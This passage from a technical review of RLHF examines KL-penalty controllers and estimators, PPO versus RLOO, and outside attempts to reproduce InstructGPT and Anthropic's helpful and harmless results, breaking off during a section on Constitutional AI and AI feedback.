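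The paper gives K as 0.1. The released code instead calculates K by dividing the number of responses in a batch by a "horizon". In the settings that Huang and colleagues reproduced, β starts at 0.15, the target is 6 nats and the horizon is 10,000. With the paper's batch of 1,024 responses, K is 0.102, so the two descriptions agree. Changing the batch size but not the horizon also changes how fast the controller adjusts β.

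The controller can hold the average KL near a target over some 2,000 batches, but it changes β too slowly to stop a sudden jump. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the KL is zero, the error is clipped at −0.2 and β falls by 2 per cent per batch. If the KL stayed low, β would halve after about 34 batches. When the KL jumped to 17.5 in one of the Hugging Face team's runs, β could still rise by only 2 per cent per batch and would have needed 35 batches to double.

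OpenAI's paper used a KL target of 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment, while the Hugging Face team used 6 for both. The team's matched sentiment curves therefore come from runs held closer to the original model than the runs that produced OpenAI's 88 per cent preference rate.

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes another outside version, which uses the same formula but generally sets K to 0.2, so β can change by up to 4 per cent per update. Lambert notes that most modern implementations have dropped the controller for a fixed penalty. OpenAI's book project had already done so, and people adjusted β between runs to get the KL they wanted.

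### Why β alone does not fix the result

In theory, β determines exactly where training should end. The policy that maximises the penalised reward is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^( r(x, y) / β )

where ∝ means "proportional to". If one response scores a point more than another, this policy multiplies its relative odds by e^(1/β). That is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and about 5 × 10²¹ for β = 0.02. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the policy's KL from the reference model would be 1/(2β²), or 50 nats for β = 0.1 and 1,250 for β = 0.02.

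Real scores do not have such long tails, but judging by these numbers, training with a small β usually stops long before it reaches the optimum. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues could calculate the best possible reward at each KL. Their policies were still well short of it after two million continuations, and longer training closed most of the gap. The final policy therefore depends on the length of the run and the learning rate as well as on β. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02 for 256,000 training episodes, and a team that trained for longer with the same coefficient could end up with a different model.

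In that case the penalty works partly by slowing the policy's move away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score at that KL, though they warned that this could depend on their settings. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), tuning β raised the gold score that PPO achieved. The two results are compatible, since a better β can make a run stop nearer its peak gold score without raising that peak.

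The same paper kept β at 0.05 for its own method, citing Huang and colleagues. *REBEL* (2024) uses the same value for PPO and several competing methods on Reddit summaries. The value one team chose for its Pythia models has thus become a common default, although the best value depends on the reward model.

### Three estimates of the same divergence

Developers have to estimate the KL divergence from the tokens that the policy generated, because an exact figure would require a sum over every possible response. John Schulman compared three estimators in a 2020 note. With ρ = π_ref / π, the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, they are

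k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Suppose that the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25. Then ρ is 0.5, and the estimates k1, k2 and k3 are 0.693, 0.240 and 0.193. For this token, k1 is more than three times as large as k3.

A single token cannot show which estimate is right, because the divergence is an average. Suppose the only other token is B, which has probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.75 under the reference model.

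| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A (policy 0.5, reference 0.25) | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| Token B (policy 0.5, reference 0.75) | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average over the policy's choices | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

The true divergence is 0.144. Both k1 and k3 are correct on average, and k2 is slightly too high. Individual values of k1 vary more and can be negative, which a divergence never is. This makes k3 more convenient for monitoring a run, and its lower variance made it popular for training too.

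### Reward or loss

Training follows the gradient of the divergence, meaning the direction in which a small change to the policy would increase it fastest. An estimator can be right about the size of the divergence and wrong about this direction. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out when this happens. For any estimator k, the gradient of its average has two parts:

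∇E[k] = E[ k · ∇log π(y | x) ] + E[ ∇k ]

The left-hand part accounts for how changing the policy changes which responses it generates, and the right-hand part for how it changes the estimate k for a given response. Code that puts the penalty in the reward treats k as a constant, so it computes only the left-hand part. If the penalty is in the loss instead, the code differentiates k and computes only the right-hand part.

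For k1, the right-hand part is the average of ∇log π, which is zero because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss gives a penalty whose gradient averages to zero. For k3, both parts contribute to the gradient, so either placement alone gives a biased gradient.

The two-token example shows the size of the errors. Let the policy's probability for token A be σ(z), with z = 0. The true gradient of the divergence with respect to z is 0.275.

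| Placement | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.275 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Loss | 0 | 0.275 | 0.250 |

With k3 in the loss, the gradient here is close to the true one, but it is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's choices instead of the policy's. With k3 in the reward, the gradient is only a tenth of the true one.

When the policy is further from the reference model, using k3 in the reward can push it even further away. Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, and the policy's probability for A has fallen to 0.05, while the reference model still gives it 0.5. With k1, the policy receives a bonus of 2.30 for choosing A and a penalty of 0.64 for choosing B, which pulls it back toward the reference model. With k3, the penalties are 6.70 for A and 0.17 for B, so the policy learns to choose A even less often.

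In the lower table, using k2 in the loss also gives the correct gradient, even though k2 overestimates the divergence itself. This holds for a single choice, and for a whole response if the code squares the response's total log-ratio. If the code squares each token's log-ratio separately, the gradient leaves out each token's effect on later ones.

### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations of k1 and k3 on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both models on 7,500 math problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

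| Configuration | Gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at all but 0.1 for Llama |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Complete or partial collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

A penalty with zero average gradient still adds noise on any finite batch, and Shah and colleagues suggest that this noise caused the instability. They attribute the collapses to the high bias and variance of the k3 estimator when it is used in the reward.

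They then compared the two stable versions. At β = 0.05, using k1 in the reward rather than k3 in the loss raised Qwen's average score by 6.2 per cent on mathematics and by 19.1 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. For Llama the gains were 15.9 and 3.7 per cent. These gains are relative, so a 6 per cent gain on a score of 50 is 3 points.

Bias may not explain the whole gap, because part of it could come from a stronger pull toward the reference model at the same nominal β. Models trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference model in forward KL, and a larger β consistently lowered scores in these experiments. Shah and colleagues say their measurements do not directly explain the difference.

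However, they also corrected k3 by putting it in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient. In the two-token example, these parts are 0.025 and 0.250, which add up to the true 0.275. With β = 0.1, this version did better on every evaluation than the version with k3 only in the loss. Both versions used the same estimator, so this comparison is better evidence that the gradient matters.

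The rewards in these experiments came from checking answers, so there was no learned reward model to over-optimise. In an extra test on predicting the behaviour of code, training without any KL penalty worked best. That is reasonable when the reward is reliable, but it is weak evidence about RLHF. The penalty was more useful when the responses came from an outdated copy of the policy, as they often do in large training runs. In that setting, either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss kept training stable, while runs without a penalty became unstable.

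*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han et al., 2025) reports a different ranking of the estimators on Sudoku puzzles. k2 worked best, while the reward collapsed with k1 and stagnated with k3. The models in this paper fill in a whole text over several steps instead of writing from left to right, and the divergence is estimated for entire responses. Estimating it this way makes k3 risky because k3 contains the ratio ρ, which can become enormous over a long response. The best estimator therefore depends on where the penalty goes and on whether the code estimates the divergence per token or per response.

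The formulas in the early OpenAI recipes put k1 in the reward, the only one of Shah and colleagues' four configurations with an unbiased gradient. PPO still makes the gradient slightly wrong because it reuses each batch of responses while the policy changes. A team today that copied InstructGPT's β of 0.02 into a program with k3 in the loss would be optimising a different objective.

### What open frameworks do

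Many outsiders would make that change without noticing. DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm made k3 in the loss popular, and training frameworks now let users put the penalty in either the reward or the loss. Shah and colleagues explain that to get k1 in the reward, verl users have to switch on the penalty in the reward and select the plain log-ratio, while OpenRLHF users have to select k1 and leave the loss option off.

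*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) traces seven such frameworks up to October 2026. TRL, Hugging Face's library, now sets the KL coefficient to zero by default. If a user chooses another value, TRL applies a correction from DeepSeek-V3.2 that multiplies the KL estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the sampling policy's probability. Differentiating that product yields both parts of the gradient.

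Correcting the KL gradient may not produce large gains everywhere. In June 2025 a developer added a corrected gradient to NVIDIA's framework, NeMo-RL, as an option, then withdrew it because experiments showed no improvement. A year later a bug fix made the corrected gradient standard in every run with a KL penalty. Two teams using NeMo-RL with the same β, one before that fix and one after, would have trained with different penalties.

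Pan read the reports on 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters and found that the developers of four had removed the KL penalty. They trained these four largely on checkable problems, so their choice is weak evidence about training against human preferences. Still, InstructGPT's use of a KL penalty doesn't show that a current flagship model was trained with one.

### Whether PPO is needed

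The early OpenAI and Anthropic recipes used PPO, which is computationally demanding. Liu and colleagues cite its repeated sampling, policy updates and value estimation. With separate networks, PPO must keep a policy, a value function, a reward model and a reference model in memory at once.

REINFORCE, a method from 1992, has no value function and no clipping. It raises the probability of each response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline. In a version called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the policy writes k responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others:

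advantage of yᵢ = R(x, yᵢ) − [ 1 / (k − 1) ] · Σ R(x, yⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

If four responses receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the baseline for the best one is 2, the mean of the other three rewards, and its advantage is 4. The others have advantages of −2.67, −1.33 and 0. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whereas PPO uses a value function to estimate how much credit each token deserves.

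PPO's first update on each batch is the REINFORCE update with a different baseline, because every probability ratio is still 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping matters only in later updates on the same batch, and in OpenAI's 2019 program it affected just 0.5 per cent of the ratios after two passes.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics*, the best-known comparison, that PPO's safeguards were designed for policies trained from scratch with very noisy gradients, whereas an RLHF policy starts as a competent language model. They trained Pythia 6.9B on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and Llama 7B on the Anthropic data only. GPT-4 then compared the models' responses with reference responses from the datasets.

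| Task and model | PPO win rate | RLOO win rate, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 67.6% | 77.9% |
| Anthropic's data, Pythia 6.9B | 29.2% | 43.7% |
| Anthropic's data, Llama 7B | 32.0% | 64.1% |

RLOO won by 10 to 32 points, and PPO's clip was active less than 5 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that simpler updates can work in RLHF, but weaker evidence that they are better than a well-tuned PPO. Huang and colleagues' best PPO run with a Pythia model of the same size won nearly 80 per cent of comparisons on the same summarisation task. Their judge was GPT-3.5, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference between the two PPO results is about as large as RLOO's lead over PPO on that task.

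Later comparisons have tried to hold more settings equal. *REBEL* gives PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE the same learning rate of 0.000003 and the same KL coefficient of 0.05. Using shared settings removes one source of unfairness but may introduce another, since the best settings may differ between methods. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) tests an algorithm that handles the KL penalty through its estimates of each token's value, and reports that the algorithm did about as well as PPO on the RLHF objective for Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. The experiments took their default settings from TRL's version of PPO, so PPO was not at an obvious disadvantage.

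Shah and colleagues trained with RLOO in their main experiments. Both RLOO and GRPO replace PPO's value function with a comparison between responses to the same prompt. DeepMind also chose update rules other than PPO for Sparrow and the first Gemma models. Little in this work suggests that PPO's combination of clipping and a value function is essential.

Good results with PPO show only that PPO was sufficient. To show that the results depended on PPO, a laboratory would have to train with another update rule, using the same data, the same reward model and comparable tuning effort. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper compares the PPO models with supervised models and GPT-3, which tests the whole RLHF stage rather than the choice of PPO. The outside comparisons make it doubtful that PPO was necessary at around 7 billion parameters, but nobody outside OpenAI can run this comparison on the 175B InstructGPT.

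PPO may still have shaped other parts of that recipe, since its value function was one reason OpenAI chose a 6B reward model. RLOO has no value function, so a team using it could more easily try a larger reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* suggests that the larger model might also work with a smaller β. Replacing PPO could therefore change which reward model and penalty work best, and a comparison that changes only the update rule would not show this.

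## Attempts to reproduce InstructGPT and Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

The main claims of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's helpful and harmless paper, both from 2022, are about whole assistants rather than parts of the recipe such as reward models, penalties and update rules.

| Laboratory | Claim | What it compared | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | People prefer a small InstructGPT to a far larger GPT-3 | InstructGPT at 1.3 billion parameters, GPT-3 at 175 billion | Labellers' choices on customers' prompts |
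| OpenAI | Mixing pretraining text into PPO reduces losses on benchmarks | PPO with and without the extra text, and GPT-3 | Public tests of reading, common sense and translation |
| Anthropic | Large models gain on benchmarks from RLHF, and small ones lose | Models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, before and after RLHF | Average score on seven public tests |
| Anthropic | Collecting fresh comparisons from updated models helps | Two 52B policies trained on equal amounts of data | Crowd workers' choices |

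Outsiders have run experiments that bear on all four claims, but always with other base models, and usually with other prompts and labellers too.

### The small model that beat the large one

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote or ranked responses to prompts. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and PPO 31,000. OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers who were not in the training data.

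The main chart in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shows how often labellers preferred each model's responses to those of a 175B model with supervised fine-tuning only. The 1.3B InstructGPT did better on this measure than the 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. Labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT's responses 85 per cent of the time over those of the 175B GPT-3, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples.

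Prompts written for InstructGPT might put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so OpenAI repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results barely changed. OpenAI also hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data, and their preferences were similar to those of the first group.

Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-3 had only been pretrained, while InstructGPT had also been trained on human demonstrations and rankings. In OpenAI's results, supervised fine-tuning alone beat GPT-3 prompted with examples, and PPO improved on supervised fine-tuning. Some of the small InstructGPT model's lead therefore probably came from imitating the demonstrations.

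OpenAI sold access to models under the InstructGPT name. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested them on the narrow task of removing offensive words from a sentence in response to written feedback. The InstructGPT model of about 1.3B parameters succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, while the 175B GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time. At about 6.7B parameters, InstructGPT succeeded less often than GPT-3 (5.4 per cent against 8.7 per cent).

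This result shows that the small model's advantage did not extend to every task, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, which was about average preferences over customers' prompts. The tested model was also probably not the one in OpenAI's paper. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that Davinci003 was the only model in OpenAI's instruct series trained with PPO. If so, the small InstructGPT that customers could use was not trained with the reinforcement learning that OpenAI's paper describes.

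### AlpacaFarm's simulated and human labellers

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm at Stanford so that researchers could develop RLHF methods without paying for human labels each time. They started from Meta's LLaMA 7B and a public set of 52,000 instructions with responses. They used 10,000 of these examples for supervised fine-tuning, another 10,000 to collect preferences and 20,000 as prompts for methods such as PPO.

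Their first simulated labeller was GPT-4 with a single prompt. It agreed with human annotators 65 per cent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (66 per cent). But its judgements varied less than people's do, so the simulation gave misleading results about over-optimisation. The team therefore created 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. A thousand simulated labels cost $6.

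To validate the simulator, the team also collected 10,000 human preference pairs and compared how methods ranked under simulated and human feedback. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means identical order. It was 0.94 without the existing models that the team had not trained, for which only the judge differed.

In the result closest to OpenAI's, PPO raised LLaMA 7B's win rate against Davinci003 from 44 to 55 per cent. People gave the preferences used for training and also judged this comparison. PPO was the best training method the team tried. This supports OpenAI's finding that people prefer a PPO model's responses to those of the supervised model it started from.

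This result is much weaker support for the claim about size. LLaMA 7B was trained on about a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3, so it was a better model for its size. Davinci003 had also been trained with RLHF, unlike the GPT-3 in OpenAI's comparison. And Davinci003 had generated the instruction data on which the Stanford team fine-tuned LLaMA, so the supervised model was partly imitating Davinci003. A closer test would compare a small RLHF model with a raw model about 100 times larger from the same family.

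Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) also used human judges in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They trained 7B models in English and Chinese, using Anthropic's released comparisons for the English reward model. On harmlessness prompts, annotators preferred the English RLHF model 62 per cent of the time and the supervised model 5 per cent. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44 and 30 per cent. The rest were presumably ties.

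OpenAI's claim that PPO improves on supervised fine-tuning therefore counts as "finding replicated", based on human judgments. The claim that a 1.3B model can beat a 175B one counts as "reimplemented only", because these experiments repeated the training method but not the comparison between model sizes.

### Mixing pretraining text into PPO

When OpenAI trained GPT-3 with ordinary PPO, the model got worse at several public benchmarks. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. OpenAI's remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a second term to the objective:

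objective = E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

The first average, over prompts x and the policy's responses y, is the usual penalised reward. The second, over passages z of pretraining text, is higher when the policy gives those passages a higher probability, so it helps the policy keep its ability to predict ordinary text. The coefficient γ sets the weight of the second average, and γ = 0 gives ordinary PPO. Unless OpenAI specifies otherwise, its "InstructGPT" results are for PPO-ptx.

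Ordinary PPO lowered scores on several benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and French-to-English translation. PPO-ptx reduced the declines on every dataset OpenAI tested and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD. Labellers liked its responses about as much as ordinary PPO's, though slightly less at larger model sizes on the prompts written for GPT-3.

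OpenAI found that strengthening the KL penalty instead of mixing in pretraining text sharply lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. One likely reason is that the KL penalty measures changes only on responses to the training prompts. If few of those prompts ask for translation, the policy can get worse at translating without increasing the penalty much. The pretraining text covers a wider range of language. OpenAI got similar results when it measured the KL divergence from GPT-3 instead of from the supervised model, so the choice of reference model was probably not the problem.

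Zheng and colleagues tested the same remedy on their Chinese model using C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. PPO lowered the score relative to the supervised model, and adding pretraining text made the decline smaller. OpenAI had reported the same pattern with a different base model, language and benchmark, so its claim counts as "finding replicated".

The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one model size and one benchmark, and the published description of the control is ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues listed a pretraining loss among the ingredients of PPO-max, their version of PPO, but their C-Eval chart shows PPO-max and PPO-ptx as different methods. The PPO-max model in the chart was presumably trained without that loss.

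### Anthropic's alignment bonus

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that RLHF raised, rather than lowered, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's 13B and 52B models when they had to answer without examples. They improved on every test except TriviaQA. With a few worked examples in the prompt, they did about as well as before RLHF. Small models suffered severe losses. The tests covered general knowledge, science questions, trivia and text completion.

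This pattern suggests that RLHF mostly helped large models understand what a question required. Worked examples give a raw model the same information, which would explain why the advantage disappeared when the prompt included them. Anthropic's programming results support this interpretation. RLHF on ordinary conversations improved the 52B code model's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but giving the original code model a suitable prompt worked slightly better. Anthropic's earlier *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* also found that modest interventions such as prompting helped larger models more.

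Anthropic noted that some of the small models' losses could be due to the comparison data and not to their size. The comparisons came almost entirely from 52B models, so the smaller policies were learning from judgements of responses unlike their own.

OpenAI's 175B model got worse at HellaSwag after ordinary PPO, while Anthropic's 52B model improved. The companies used different base models, question formats and training data. OpenAI also began with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, whereas Anthropic's only step before reinforcement learning was context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it had been given a helpful prompt. Neither company released its models, so outsiders cannot vary these factors one at a time to explain the different results.

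Outside evidence supports the losses in smaller models better than the gains in larger ones. The 7B model that declined on C-Eval was smaller than the models in which Anthropic saw gains. Yong Lin and colleagues found a pronounced alignment tax when they applied RLHF to the open 3B model OpenLLaMA. The claim that smaller models lose performance can therefore count as "finding replicated", though these experiments don't show that size was the cause.

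The benchmark bonus for large models is rated "reimplemented only". A fair test would train models of various sizes on human preferences alone and compare each with its pretrained version. Many later open models score better than their pretrained versions, but their developers also trained them on mathematics, code and other material close to the benchmarks. Anthropic warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones, and most of the outside experiments covered here used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

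### Fresh comparisons from updated models

Anthropic collected new comparisons and retrained about once a week. Each time, it trained a new model on all the comparisons collected so far, instead of continuing to train the last one. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so Anthropic used several snapshots at once to keep the data varied.

Crowd workers clearly preferred the resulting model to one trained on the original data. But the preferred model had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings, so Anthropic ran the experiment described earlier, which used equal numbers of comparisons. That experiment covered only helpfulness and one pair of training runs, and did not test the weekly schedule.

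The obvious explanation is that old comparisons provide little information about a policy that has changed a lot. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the starting model's exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion, in Anthropic's plots. Responses that the new policy writes routinely would almost never have appeared in data collected from the old one.

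Dong and colleagues set out to build a version of this loop that outsiders could run, because the materials behind the Claude results and similar results for Meta's Llama 2 were not fully available. They started from Llama 3 8B. Fresh human labels were too expensive, so they trained a model on public preference datasets and used it to choose between the policy's new responses.

They also replaced PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model during training. DPO starts from the ideal policy for the penalised reward, π* ∝ π_ref · e^(r/β). Rearranging that formula gives the reward:

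r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the usual reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

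Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved the probability of the rejected one. The quantity inside σ is then 0.139, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.626. In each round of the loop, the policy generates new pairs, the preference model labels them, and DPO trains the policy on all the data accumulated so far.

Dong and colleagues report strong results on chat benchmarks and cite many other studies in which repeated rounds beat training once on a fixed dataset. This work supports Anthropic's general finding. It also separates the effects of new responses and new human judgements, which Anthropic's experiment added together. Dong and colleagues label new responses with a fixed preference model and add no new human judgements, so any gain must come from applying what the model learned earlier to new responses. They conjecture that this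 works because judging responses generalises better than writing them.

However, a fixed labeller repeats its mistakes, such as overrating long answers, in every round. Anthropic collected fresh human labels partly because they could reveal such errors.

Even retraining on fresh data may not be enough, according to Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. Standard methods treat the reward model as fixed while they update the policy, but the policy's responses will become the reward model's next training data. Gauthier and colleagues show that a policy which took this into account would maximise

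effective reward = r(x, y) + ⟨ g, I(x, y) ⟩

The vector I(x, y) is the change that training on this response would make to the reward model's parameters, and g is the direction that would raise the policy's average score. The angle brackets denote the dot product of the two vectors, so the extra term measures how training on the response would affect future scores. If the reward model currently overrates a response, accurate feedback on it will tend to lower those scores, and the term is negative. PPO omits this term and keeps exploiting the overrated responses. According to the paper's analysis, retraining on such responses can reinforce the reward model's errors, especially if the model is too simple to represent what people want.

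Llama-3.2-1B gave better-aligned responses when an approximate correction was added to its training. However, the theory assumes that the reward model learns only from the current policy's responses. Anthropic kept its older data and collected responses from several snapshots, which should make collapse less likely. The theory is a good reason to watch for collapse over many rounds, but it doesn't overturn Anthropic's experiment. The benefit of fresh comparisons counts as "finding replicated", although the open work mostly used models as labellers.

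### What the outsiders had to replace

None of these projects reproduced InstructGPT or Anthropic's assistant, because each replaced several ingredients at once.

| System | Base model | Source of prompts | Source of preferences | Update rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | Mostly OpenAI's customers | About 40 contractors | PPO-ptx |
| Anthropic's assistant | Anthropic's own, up to 52B | Crowd workers and a language model | Crowd workers | PPO |
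| AlpacaFarm | LLaMA 7B | Public instruction data | Simulated annotators, with human pairs for validation | PPO and several others |
| Secrets of RLHF | LLaMA 7B and a Chinese version | Helpfulness and harmlessness prompts | Anthropic's released pairs and hired Chinese annotators | PPO-max |
| RLHF Workflow | Llama 3 8B | Public datasets | A model trained on public preferences | Repeated DPO |

OpenAI's results show how much the prompts and examples matter. OpenAI fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred these models to OpenAI's supervised model, which had the same base model, only 29.8 and 26.8 per cent of the time respectively. Public collections contain many classification and question-answering tasks, but these made up only about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while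 open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. An outside team that used public tasks instead of customers' prompts could therefore get a much less popular assistant even if its code were correct.

Anthropic's released pairs remove one of these problems, but they compare responses from Anthropic's models, so a reward model that uses them is trained on few responses like those of a 7B LLaMA policy. Anthropic had this difficulty with its own small models, which were harder to train stably. Despite this mismatch, models more than 50 times smaller than the ones that produced the data did improve.

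*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports that developers have used Anthropic's dataset to train more than 200 models. Most of those models are not tests of Anthropic's claims, and the paper says it is still unclear how far the dataset makes models less harmful.

Replacing parts of a recipe also makes disagreements between results hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues found that a KL penalty was critical for keeping long PPO runs stable, whereas Anthropic had thought its own penalty, with a coefficient one-fiftieth as large, might be unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues also tried starting PPO from a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning, and its language ability deteriorated badly. Anthropic had succeeded without a supervised stage of that kind. The difference could come from Anthropic's context distillation, its much larger models or its better-matched preference data. Zheng and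 colleagues did not test the effect of model size, so their experiments can't show which.

These studies are still relevant to the original claims because those claims were general. OpenAI did not limit its claim about the benefit of PPO-ptx to GPT-3, and Anthropic recommended fresh data as a method others could use. Seeing the same effects in other models therefore supports the claims, though it can't confirm the original percentages.

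### Whether open assistants have made the question moot

One could argue that these reproductions no longer matter, because anyone can now download a much better assistant than InstructGPT and read how its developers trained it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released Tülu 3 in November 2024 with its training data, code and weights. The recipe starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 and applies supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A year later the institute released Olmo 3 and published its pretraining data as well. Outsiders can study or rerun these recipes far more thoroughly than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

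The objection is right for a team that only wants to build a good assistant. Such a team doesn't need to recover GPT-3's training prompts and would be better off starting from a recent open recipe.

But these assistants show only that a recipe of this general kind works, not that the causes OpenAI and Anthropic named were responsible for the results in 2022. Tülu 3's developers used GPT-4o to choose the preferred responses, so the model's success shows little about what 40 contractors' rankings contributed to InstructGPT. Tülu 3's base model is also much stronger than GPT-3, and its final training stage rewards correct answers instead of human approval. Any of these changes could explain a good result.

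OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute to pretrain the 175B GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). Supervised fine-tuning at that size took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO-ptx took 60, together less than 2 per cent of the pretraining compute. OpenAI concluded from this and the 1.3B model's success that investing in alignment was then more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for its customers' tasks.

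If most of the 1.3B InstructGPT's lead came from the demonstrations, a developer could get much of the benefit without a reward model or PPO. Dubois and colleagues mention that some people had begun to question the importance of reinforcement learning because OpenAI's earlier Davinci002 already worked very well without PPO. The AlpacaFarm result suggests that PPO does add something. Neither that result nor a better assistant built from different components can show how much PPO added to the 1.3B InstructGPT.

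## AI feedback and written principles as the source of reward

Most of the teams that rebuilt the 2022 assistants used language models as labellers because human labellers cost too much. Anthropic had already replaced some of its labellers with a model, partly to save labour and partly so that people could read the training's goals. Its method, Constitutional AI, takes the reward for harmlessness from a model that applies a short list of written principles.

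The general name for this approach is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Liu and colleagues describe it as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response to another with the probability that a language model does. The rest of the recipe can stay the same. How well this works depends on how closely the model's choices match people's and how its biases affect the policy.

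### Critique, revision and AI labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with an assistant that Anthropic had trained on human feedback about helpfulness only. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had written the rest. After each answer, they asked the assistant to criticise it according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and then to rewrite it. They did this four times per prompt, drawing a principle each time.

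In one example from the paper, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the revised answer advises against it. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

The second stage follows RLHF except for the source of the labels. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a principle. The label is the feedback model's relative confidence in answer A:

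p = P(A) / ( P(A) + P(B) )

loss = −p · log σ( r_A − r_B ) − (1 − p) · log σ( r_B − r_A )

Here r_A and r_B are the preference model's scores for the two responses. If p is 1, this is the usual reward-model loss, which keeps falling as the gap r_A − r_B grows. For p strictly between 0 and 1, the loss is smallest when the gap equals log( p / (1 − p) ), which is 0.41 for p = 0.6 and 1.39 for p = 0.8.

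This probably explains why policies gave more extreme responses when the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. The model usually stated in its reasoning which response was better, and this pushed p close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues got better results by forcing p to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, which limited the gap implied by any single label to 0.41.

The preference model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The paper's claim that its method needs no human labels therefore applies only to harmlessness. Human preferences still shaped the helpfulness part of the reward and the assistant that wrote the first answers. Reinforcement learning then used the same settings as for Anthropic's earlier assistant.

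### What Anthropic claimed and released

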